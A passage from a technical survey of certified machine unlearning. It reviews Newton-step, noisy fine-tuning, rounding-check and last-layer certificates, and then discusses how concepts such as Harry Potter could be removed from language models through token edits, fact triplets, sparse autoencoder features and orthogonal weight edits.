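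These tests measure whether influence scores find or rank the right examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies a common measure to GPT-2. It retrains 100 models, each on half the data, and compares the order of their predicted losses with that of their actual losses. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change the score. A certificate, however, needs a limit on the size of the error, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* warns that its own retraining test does not show that the scores predict the size of retraining's effect. It also warns that the scores may miss redundancy, where only removing a whole group of sentences has a measurable effect.

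### Damping the Hessian

Damping makes the Hessian invertible by adding a constant κ to all its eigenvalues. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, use the step

w = ŵ − (H + κI)⁻¹g,

where H and g are the Hessian and gradient of the average loss on the retained data at the original weights ŵ. In the two-minima example, with κ = 5, the step from w = 0.3 goes to about 0.8, towards the minimum instead of up the hill.

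Zhang and colleagues also keep the weights within a distance C of zero during training. If κ is larger than the norm of H, they prove that the updated weights are within

2C(MC + κ)/(κ + ν)

of the retrained ones. M limits how fast the Hessian changes, and ν is its smallest eigenvalue.

The proof does not need convexity, but the bound is very weak. The original and retrained weights both lie within C of zero, so they are at most 2C apart even if the developer changes nothing. The bound is lower than 2C only if ν exceeds MC, which requires the loss to curve steeply upwards in every direction. In networks, ν is commonly zero or negative, and the bound is then at least 2C.

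For a CIFAR-10 network with C = 20, and so 2C = 40, Zhang and colleagues compared the bound with the measured distance:

| Damping κ | Published bound | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.17 |

With κ at 10,000 the step is almost zero, so 26.17 is essentially the distance between the original and the retrained model. No smaller amount of damping brought the model any closer to the retrained one. The published bounds are also too low. Zhang and colleagues later corrected the theorem's term for estimating the inverse Hessian from samples, but the table still fits the old formula. With the correction, the bounds for κ of 10 or more rise to between about 2,700 and 3,100.

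Zhang and colleagues also guessed the constants. Because practical limits are hard to find, they set M and the corresponding limit for the gradient to 1, and ν to 0. Yet they measured a Hessian norm of about 12 on their MNIST network, which is impossible if the gradient limit is 1. Even with these guesses, ε ranged from 100 to 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, one probability may be 10⁴³ times the other, and at δ = 1, every method satisfies the definition.

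Their largest network was a ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. After they deleted 1,000 random house-number images, its test accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The update was more than ten times as fast as retraining. But a model that barely changes will also keep its accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the update lowered accuracy on the deleted images only from 88.0% to 87.8%, while retraining lowered it to 82.7%.

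*On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) chooses the damping automatically, starting from the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, so that all eigenvalues of the damped Hessian are positive. The full Hessian for ResNet-18 would have more than 10¹⁴ entries, so in practice both methods only estimate its products with vectors.

### Recording the training run

Qiao and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian by following the training run. They estimate how the weights would have developed if training had left out one example but kept the same starting weights and data order. Let v be the estimated difference between the weights in that run and those in the real one. A training step without the example multiplies v by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian on the current batch. A step that includes the example also adds the example's gradient, multiplied by η and divided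 by the batch size.

The developer stores the final v for every example and deletes an example by adding its v to the weights, which takes milliseconds. To delete several examples, the developer adds the sum of their vectors to the weights.

This approach needs neither a minimum nor an inverse, and the shared starting point makes it likely that both runs end in the same valley. Qiao and colleagues state that their guarantee also applies to non-convex losses. But v is a linear approximation, and wherever the loss curves downwards, multiplying by I − ηH enlarges v and any error in it. The developer would also have to store 550 billion numbers for 50,000 images and 11 million weights.

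### Noisy training and noisy fine-tuning

Other methods rely on noise instead of curvature. If every training step adds random noise, the distribution of the weights can eventually depend on the data but not on the starting point. After a deletion, further noisy steps on the retained data move this distribution towards the one that retraining would have produced.

Koloskova and colleagues review three such methods from 2023 and 2024. All three assume a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a limited rate, and the developer must know that rate to set the noise. In one of them, Rewind-to-Delete, the noise grows exponentially with the rate. All three also require noise during the original training, so a developer cannot apply them to a model already trained without it.

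Koloskova and colleagues replace smoothness with clipping, which shortens any vector that exceeds a set length:

1. The developer clips the original weights to length C₀.
2. At each step, the developer computes a gradient on the retained data and clips it to length C₁.
3. The weights move along the clipped gradient and shrink slightly through weight decay. The developer then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
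4. After T such steps, ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data restores accuracy.

The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from the retrained model. After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use the same data, and clipping ensures that a step with learning rate η pushes them at most 2ηC₁ further apart, whatever the shape of the loss. The noise then hides the remaining difference. Without weight decay, it is enough to set

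σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T).

The final fine-tuning does not weaken the certificate, because it never uses the deleted data.

They tested networks with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, deleting a random 10% of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to reach each accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning |
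|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

These are low accuracies for CIFAR-10. In another test, Koloskova and colleagues added three new layers to a frozen ResNet-18 that had been trained on public images, and unlearned only in the new layers. This reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining those layers. On the harder CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

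The method is hard to scale because every weight receives the same amount of noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. One CIFAR-10 run used η = 0.01, C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and σ = 0.25. With 20,000 weights, the noise in a single step has a length of about 35. The clipped original weights have a length of at most 20, and the gradient moves them by at most 0.1. With a billion weights, the noise would have a length of about 7,900.

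### Guarantees that hold for every starting model

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that such a guarantee is too strong to be useful. The clipping proof never uses the fact that the starting model was trained. It holds for any two starting points, so noisy fine-tuning from the trained model must give nearly the same result as noisy fine-tuning from random weights. They prove that

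P(failure from random weights) ≤ e^ε · P(failure from the trained model) + 2δ,

where failure means falling short of a chosen accuracy. Suppose that T steps from the trained model fall short of 80% accuracy only 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, T steps from random weights then fall short at most 2.7% of the time. But training from random weights on the retained data is a form of retraining. If it succeeds in T steps, unlearning has saved nothing over the fastest way to retrain. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards does not change this, because the developer can apply it to either result.

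The argument covers any method that has such a guarantee and fixes its number of steps without regard to the starting model. It does not rule out a saving over a developer's usual way of retraining, which may not be the fastest. This may explain the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured. In the CIFAR-10 run described above, weight decay halves the weights at every step, so after 30 noisy steps less than a billionth of the original weights remains. Almost no information from the original model can have survived, though Koloskova and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning then recovers it. More likely, the noisy steps produce a better starting point than the usual random weights, and retraining could start from it too.

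Dolgova and Stich also derive the minimum noise this kind of proof needs. Their formula gives an ε of roughly 6 to 8 for the printed settings of that run, which does not seem to match the stated ε of 1.

Dolgova and Stich respond by proving a narrower guarantee. A certificate only has to compare two starting points, the model trained on all the data and the model trained without the forget set. They therefore replace the clipping radius with a limit B that the distance between these two models exceeds only with small probability. They estimate B from ten pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair use the same starting weights, random seeds and data order, but one is trained without a random tenth of the data or without a whole class. Dolgova and Stich also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. Each weight in the active block still receives the same amount of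 noise, but the rest of the network stays intact while that block is noised.

On CIFAR-10, standard noisy fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. After the new method deleted one CIFAR-10 class, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining. The deletion took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

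The certificate depends on B, and ten pairs of training runs are too few to establish it. Even if B is the largest of ten measured distances, the next one has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding it. The certificate should add this chance to δ, which the paper sets to 10⁻⁵. Supporting a δ that small by sampling alone would take around 100,000 pairs. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional and that a different kind of deletion needs a new estimate of B. Since every pair includes a retrained model, the calibration saves computation only if the developer expects many similar requests.

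### Feature and class requests

The theorems for damping and noisy fine-tuning allow any forget set, including a whole class. Unlike the bound for the Newton step on a convex loss, their bounds don't grow with the number of deleted examples, because they already assume the worst possible distance between the original and the retrained model. Koloskova and colleagues tested only random deletions, whereas Dolgova and Stich also deleted whole classes.

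None of these papers proves a certificate for changing features or labels. The extension looks straightforward for noisy fine-tuning. The proof requires both runs to use the same edited dataset D', which can come from deleting rows or from setting a column to zero. The certificate would compare the unlearned network with one trained on D' and put through the same noisy steps. With the method of Dolgova and Stich, the developer would have to re-estimate B from pairs of models trained on the original and the edited data.

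ResNet-18 is the largest network for which any of these methods certifies every weight. For that network, the ε of Zhang and colleagues is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, and the guarantee of Dolgova and Stich depends on an estimated distance. Koloskova and colleagues need no such estimate, but the networks they fully certify have at most 20,000 weights.

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, adapted the Newton step to language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters by keeping only the interactions within small blocks of weights. They use it as a practical method and acknowledge that certified removal does not apply directly to non-convex networks.

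### Rounding

Even a complete proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the certificate still holds for the rounded model that the developer releases.

Their main case is ridge regression, where the exact retrained weights θ' solve Hθ' = B, and H and B are sums over the retained examples. After each deletion, the developer subtracts one example's contribution from the stored sums, and each subtraction adds a rounding error. After many deletions, a model's weights can satisfy the equation given by the stored sums exactly and still be too far from the retrained weights.

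The check compares the released weights θ with θ' without computing θ'. If P is an approximate inverse of H, then

θ' − θ = (I − PH)(θ' − θ) + P(B − Hθ).

If the norm of I − PH is at most q < 1 and the length of P(B − Hθ) is at most r, then the distance between θ and θ' is at most r/(1 − q). For example, q = 0.1 and r = 0.009 give a distance of at most 0.01. The software rounds q and r upwards and allows for the errors in the stored sums, so rounding cannot make the bound too small.

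In a stress test, a check of the stored equation alone accepted nearly all the models that were too far from retraining. The new check accepted none of them, but at first it certified only 4,838 of the 7,293 models that were close enough. Zhao and colleagues also applied the new check to a linear classifier with 3,073 weights on top of a frozen Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It certified the classifier at all 21 points they tested, in about a second each. The certificate covers only the classifier, not the language model.

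They applied the same approach to earlier certified methods. For the Newton step of Guo and colleagues, accounting for rounding made a difference of up to four requests in when the developer has to retrain. All 15 ScaleGUN certificates they checked remained valid.

The storage format alone can make a certificate impossible. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16, which is common for language models, uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.4% in BF16, compared with 0.05% in FP16. No set of BF16 weights was close enough to the retrained model to meet the tolerance that Zhao and colleagues had set, but FP16 weights could meet it.

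The comparison with θ' requires retraining to give a unique model, as it does for ridge regression. A deep network with many minima has no single θ' against which to measure the rounding error.

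## Fixed representations and concepts without a column in language models

The usual way to avoid a non-convex loss is to keep the weights of a trained network fixed and train only a linear layer on the features it computes. This layer is an ordinary logistic or ridge regression with a strongly convex loss, so the certificates for deleted examples and flipped labels apply to it unchanged. Edits to input features are harder to handle, because overwriting one value, such as a person's age, can change every feature the network computes for that person.

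### Certifying only the last layer

Guo and colleagues tested this approach in 2020 on photographs and text. For the photographs, they used a million images from LSUN, a dataset of ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and churches. The fixed network was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A linear layer without support for removals reached 88.6% accuracy. With enough noise and a strong enough penalty to support over 10,000 removals at ε = 1, accuracy fell to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

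The LSUN experiment used ten classifiers, each trained to separate one scene from a balanced sample of the others, so an average image appears in the training data of about two of them. If the stated ε applies to each classifier separately, the ε for the whole model is about 2 for such an image.

The text dataset was SST, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and the fixed network was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The ordinary classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, and supporting many removals again reduced accuracy only slightly. A removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining.

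With ridge regression, the last layer needs no noise, because the developer can subtract an example from the stored sums and solve for the exact weights again. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) applies this to several organisations that train a shared layer without pooling their data. The owner of a deleted example sends the server only that example's contribution to each sum. On four benchmarks, the weights matched those from retraining to within a relative error of 10⁻⁹.

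### A network trained on private data

If the network's own training data may also need to be removed, Guo and colleagues propose training the network with differential privacy. They prove that if the network is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and the last layer satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-certified removal, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal.

The developer updates only the last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Ignoring δ, updating a network's last layer instead of retraining that layer changes the probability that the final model falls in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε₂. Replacing the network trained on all the data with one trained without the deleted example changes that probability by at most a further factor of e^ε₁.

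They tested the theorem on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with support for ten removals. At a total ε of about 0.1, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy, while a private network with a removable last layer reached 71.2%. Always answering with the most common digit would give about 20%, so the fully private network had learned very little. The network under the removable layer had almost the same level of privacy, so its features were probably close to random, and most of the 71.2% came from fitting a linear layer to them with much less noise.

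This approach does not extend well to concepts. The network's share of ε grows in proportion to the number of deleted examples, so ten removals at a total of 0.1 require an ε₁ of about 0.01 per image. If a concept appears in 10,000 examples, deleting them all brings the same network's share to about 100. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that deleting one example from a differentially private model requires no change, even if the model has learned the concept behind that example perfectly.

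### A concept inside the fixed network

Suppose some of the SST reviews are of the Harry Potter films, and the developer deletes them all with a certified update. The certificate compares RoBERTa plus the updated layer with RoBERTa plus a retrained layer. Any measurement that uses only RoBERTa gives the same result in both cases, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 no matter how much RoBERTa encodes about Harry Potter. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address information inside the fixed network.

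Suppose a network's last layer is trained to detect passages about Harry Potter, and the developer then deletes every example used to train that layer. If the layer was fitted by ridge regression, exact removal sets all its weights to zero. But if the network's features separate these passages from others, anyone can train a new last layer on a few labelled passages and restore a working detector. Linear erasure of the features would block linear detectors, but that is a separate guarantee with its own limits.

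The approach also depends on which data counts as public. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody will ask to remove any of the billion Instagram pictures, but the people in them might well do so.

### Text as both input and target

A large language model already has a linear last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary from the model's representation of the preceding text. If a developer fixes everything below this layer and penalizes its weights, its loss is strongly convex, and each position in each document is one training example. In principle, the developer could then certify unlearning in this layer.

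With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last layer has about 524 million weights, and its full Hessian has more than 10¹⁷ entries. Some models also use the same matrix to embed input tokens, so the layer cannot change while the rest of the model stays fixed. The larger problem is that the representations come from training on the documents that someone may want to remove. A certificate for the last layer would compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference that uses those same representations.

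Certifying the whole model would require solving the non-convexity problem, but even a complete solution would need an edited dataset D'. For a table, the request determines D' by specifying which row, column or label to change. Text lacks these clear boundaries because each token is first a label and then part of the input for later tokens.

### A character as a token or a label

To remove Harry Potter from a language model, a developer could start by deleting every "Harry" and "Potter" token from the training text, giving D'. A model retrained on D' would have no examples of the name, but it could still learn that a boy with a scar on his forehead studied at Hogwarts and defeated Voldemort. The remaining words act as proxies, as a correlated column does after feature revocation. The edit would also delete "Harry" from "Harry Truman" and "Potter" from "Beatrix Potter". Zeroing the tokens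 can't replace deleting them, because the lemma that justifies zeroing a column does not cover learned token vectors.

If the developer changes labels instead, they need a replacement for each one. If D' replaces "Harry Potter" with "Peter Smith" throughout, the retrained model learns everything about the character under the new name. If the developer replaces the name only where it is the prediction target and leaves it in the input, the model learns not to write "Harry Potter". It gives another name when asked who defeated Voldemort, but it can still answer correctly when asked whom Harry Potter defeated.

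Token edits suit requests to remove a fixed string whose positions can be listed. For example, Warnecke and colleagues removed a telephone number that appeared in a known sentence, so they could list every position where it occurred.

### A list of documents

Deleting whole documents avoids choosing a replacement, but the developer needs a complete list of the documents to delete. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of the listed examples, from "unlearning", which removes a concept that the examples represent. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without any example of the concept, including those missing from the list. If the list is complete, the two goals are the same.

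Their definition is a sketch without an algorithm or proof, and they acknowledge that in practice a developer may be unable to specify the complete set. An incomplete list doesn't determine the concept, since ten passages about Harry Potter could equally be examples of wizards, children's novels or British boarding schools. A search for "Harry Potter" would miss a forum post that compares a strict teacher to Snape, but would find a news report that mentions the books once in a list of bestsellers.

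The missing documents can matter a great deal. Suppose 100,000 documents discuss the character and the developer finds 99% of them. A certificate for deleting those 99,000 would be valid, but the reference model, retrained without them, would still learn from the other 1,000. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which methods designed for a complete list of corrupted training data failed badly when only part of the corruption was known.

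An unlearned language model can closely match a retrained one on the listed text and still retain the facts in other wordings. Yang and Yeung found this when they compared unlearned and retrained models on the wordings used in training and unlearning. The unlearned models that did well on this comparison had an average loss on reworded facts 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. Methods that changed the loss on particular sentences were the most affected, with 77% to 87% of the models they produced failing the screen for remaining knowledge. Methods that directly edited the weights removed the facts across wordings but damaged knowledge that was meant to stay.

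For some abilities, there may be no complete list of training examples to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a model can learn from many different kinds of picture. They exclude such abilities from their definition of unlearning because there is no natural subset of the data that could be removed to give a meaningful reference model.

### A concept as a set of facts

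Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define removal without any reference to training data. They write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The concept is the set U of all triplets in the model's internal knowledge that have Harry Potter as subject or object. Let g(x) be the set of triplets that a reader, or another language model, can extract from a text x. The requirement is that for every prompt x and every triplet u in U,

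if u is not in g(x), then u is not in g(x followed by the model's answer).

The model may state a fact only if the prompt already contains it. Answering "Harry Potter" to the prompt "Who defeated Voldemort?" breaks this rule, because the prompt and answer together contain a triplet that the prompt alone does not.

Yamashita and colleagues say that checking this for every prompt is impractical, so they use two tests instead. The node test gives the model facts about the character and checks that it does not name him. The edge test gives the model his name and a relation, such as where he studied, and checks that it does not complete the fact. A model trained on changed labels alone, as described above, could pass the node test but fail the edge test.

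To unlearn a concept, their method prompts the model for triplets about it, keeps those that the original model classifies as true, and trains the model to make them less likely. It repeats the prompt throughout unlearning so that facts which surface later also become targets. It also lowers the probability of explanatory passages about the concept that the original model generated. In tests on real people and TOFU's fictional authors, the method suppressed both names and facts while preserving unrelated knowledge. It can target only the facts that the model produces when prompted.

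The paper proves nothing about the result, and its definition would be hard to certify as written. A model that samples its answers gives every string some probability, however small, so it can never satisfy the requirement with certainty. Even a model that never learned about Harry Potter could violate it, because a chance "yes" to the question of whether he defeated Voldemort completes the triplet. Yet a model that returns an empty answer to every prompt passes. A workable version would have to bound the rate of violations over stated prompts, as behavioural certificates do, and add a condition on usefulness. The definition also covers only facts in triplet form, and Yamashita and colleagues leave knowledge of how to do something to future work.

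### Features of a sparse autoencoder

Another candidate for the unit is a direction inside the network. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature by a learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Many features are active on a recognisable kind of text. For example, one might be active mainly on passages about Harry Potter.

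Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use these features to change a model's weights:

1. The developer collects documents about the target concept and comparison documents about related material, such as other fantasy novels.
2. The developer selects features that are active on many more tokens in the target documents, and keeps those whose total activation there is also much higher.
3. Fine-tuning reduces these features on the target documents and holds the model's representations of the comparison documents close to the original.

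On WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, CRISP lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU, an older method that pushes whole representations in a random direction, lowered the same two accuracies to 34.5% and 67.8%. However, CRISP also reduced the fluency of the model's writing on the topic from 1.24 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2. These results are measurements on particular questions and give no bound for others.

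Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. Their method measures the share of a prompt's tokens on which any selected feature is active. If this share exceeds a threshold, usually the level that 95% of ordinary texts stay below, the method sets the selected features to a large negative value. They tested a small Gemma model on biology questions it had answered correctly whatever the order of the options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%, while the next best method lowered it to 50.0%.

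The paper's theorems concern how to choose and use the features. Under a Gaussian model of the output, a feature's average squared activation is proportional to the effect of switching it off. A threshold on the share of active tokens is the best possible detector for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the ratio of a text's probability under the unwanted distribution to its probability under the ordinary one never falls as that share rises. Neither result limits what the model can still produce about the concept, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

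A certificate for a feature would also need the feature to be well defined, and several studies suggest that it is not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed, and some of their features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a feature for Harry Potter broke down into "wizard", "schoolboy" and "England" in the same way, removing those parts would damage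 many other concepts.

Overlap between concepts causes similar damage in image generators. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes that autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features but does nothing to keep concepts apart. Suppressing one concept's features can therefore harm other concepts that share them. To address this, the paper proposes training the autoencoder with concept labels.

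A group of features may be a better unit than a single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across random initializations carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features have little effect individually, but together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, and each autoencoder divides these subspaces differently.

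Even a perfectly reproducible subspace would not fit the definition of certified unlearning. An internal direction cannot be left out of D' as a row, a column or a label can, because directions form during training. A retrained network may also arrange its representations differently, so the direction in the original network may have no counterpart in the reference. A developer can guarantee that a chosen feature is always zero by setting it to zero, but the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may still carry information about the character.

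### A proof about what stays

Some concepts are hard to separate from their neighbours because the same knowledge has harmless and harmful uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method for such concepts, but its proof concerns the harmless uses rather than the harmful ones.

The developer runs the model on harmless prompts from the same field and records the activations that enter each layer to be edited. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors along the main directions of these activations, chosen to cover 95% of their average squared length. The method then changes the layer's weights from W to

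W + B(I − VVᵀ),

where B is whatever update best suppresses the unwanted text. If an activation h lies entirely in the protected directions, then h = Vc for some vector c. Since VᵀV is the identity, (I − VVᵀ)Vc = Vc − Vc = 0, and the layer's output for h does not change.

The proof doesn't rule out side effects. On average, up to 5% of the squared length of the harmless activations lies outside the protected directions, and the effect on that part depends on the size of B, which the theorem doesn't limit. The unprotected part may be larger on prompts unlike the ones the developer recorded.

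For removal, the theorem is a constraint. If the developer protects text about other fantasy novels, then whatever part of a Harry Potter passage lies in the same directions passes through the edited layer exactly as before. On average, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions in the edited layers, so most of the space remained available. How much of the unwanted concept lies there is an empirical question, and the measured results vary widely:

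| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmful requests answered | 22.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Harmful requests answered | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Accuracy, WMDP cybersecurity | 38.4% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy, WMDP cybersecurity | 41.1% | 39.1% |

The first two rows come from a fine-tuned version of the method, and the other two from a version that computes the edit in one step. Accuracy on matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6% or higher in all four cases. In a separate test on Qwen, Ronchetti put a harmless worked example before each harmful request. The original model then answered 37.4% of the harmful requests, and the edited model answered 15.8%. Without the example, the edited model answered 1.5%.

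### Equal outputs from different features

Dolgova and colleagues, in the paper that contains the shortcut construction described earlier, come closest to a theory of what unlearning does to a network's features. They prove that a network can match a retrained one on every output and still differ from it after a single further training step.

Consider a network with features φ(x) and a linear last layer, and train only the last layer for one step on an example a. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output on a, and η is the step size, the output on any other example b changes by

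−η (φ(a)·φ(b)) g.

If the unlearned and retrained networks start with equal outputs, g is the same for both. Their outputs can stay equal after every such step only if φ(a)·φ(b) is the same in both networks for every pair of examples a and b.

In an example that is not from the paper, the retrained network has one feature, equal to 1 on every passage. The unlearned network has the same feature and a second one, equal to 1 on passages about Harry Potter and −1 on all others. Its last layer gives the second feature a weight of zero, and the two networks have the same output on every passage. After one step on a single Harry Potter passage, the retrained network's output changes by −ηg on every passage, while the unlearned network's output changes by −2ηg on passages about Harry Potter and not at all on the others. One labelled passage is therefore enough to separate the two groups in the unlearned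 network's outputs.

A certificate for all the weights would limit such differences, because applying the same further training to two distributions of models cannot make them easier to distinguish. A test of outputs does not limit these differences. A certificate for the last layer of a fixed network avoids the mismatch only because the reference model contains the same features, including the one for Harry Potter.

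Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods by using them to remove 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. Most methods did well on standard measures, but none closely recovered the features of retrained networks. To see whether this mattered, they kept each network's features fixed and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Retrained networks reached 90.3% accuracy. Networks fine-tuned on the retained data reached 79.6%, and those trained on random labels for the deleted images reached 75.5%. An influence-function method reached 89.7%, but its features had barely changed from those of the original network, which also scored 89.7%.

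They prove that two of these failures are inherent to the methods in the shortcut construction. Let f be the fraction of the data that the developer deletes. Training on random labels, with or without fine-tuning on the retained data, leaves the shortcut (1 − f)/(2f) times as strong as the feature that retraining would learn. This ratio is about 50 for f = 1%, whereas retraining reduces it to zero. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted data, eventually reaches the right balance but can take almost as long as retraining.

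Finally, they corrected some unlearned networks directly by adding the features that retrained networks had and these networks lacked. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, whereas adding random features did not. The correction needs features from retrained networks, so a developer could not use it to avoid retraining.
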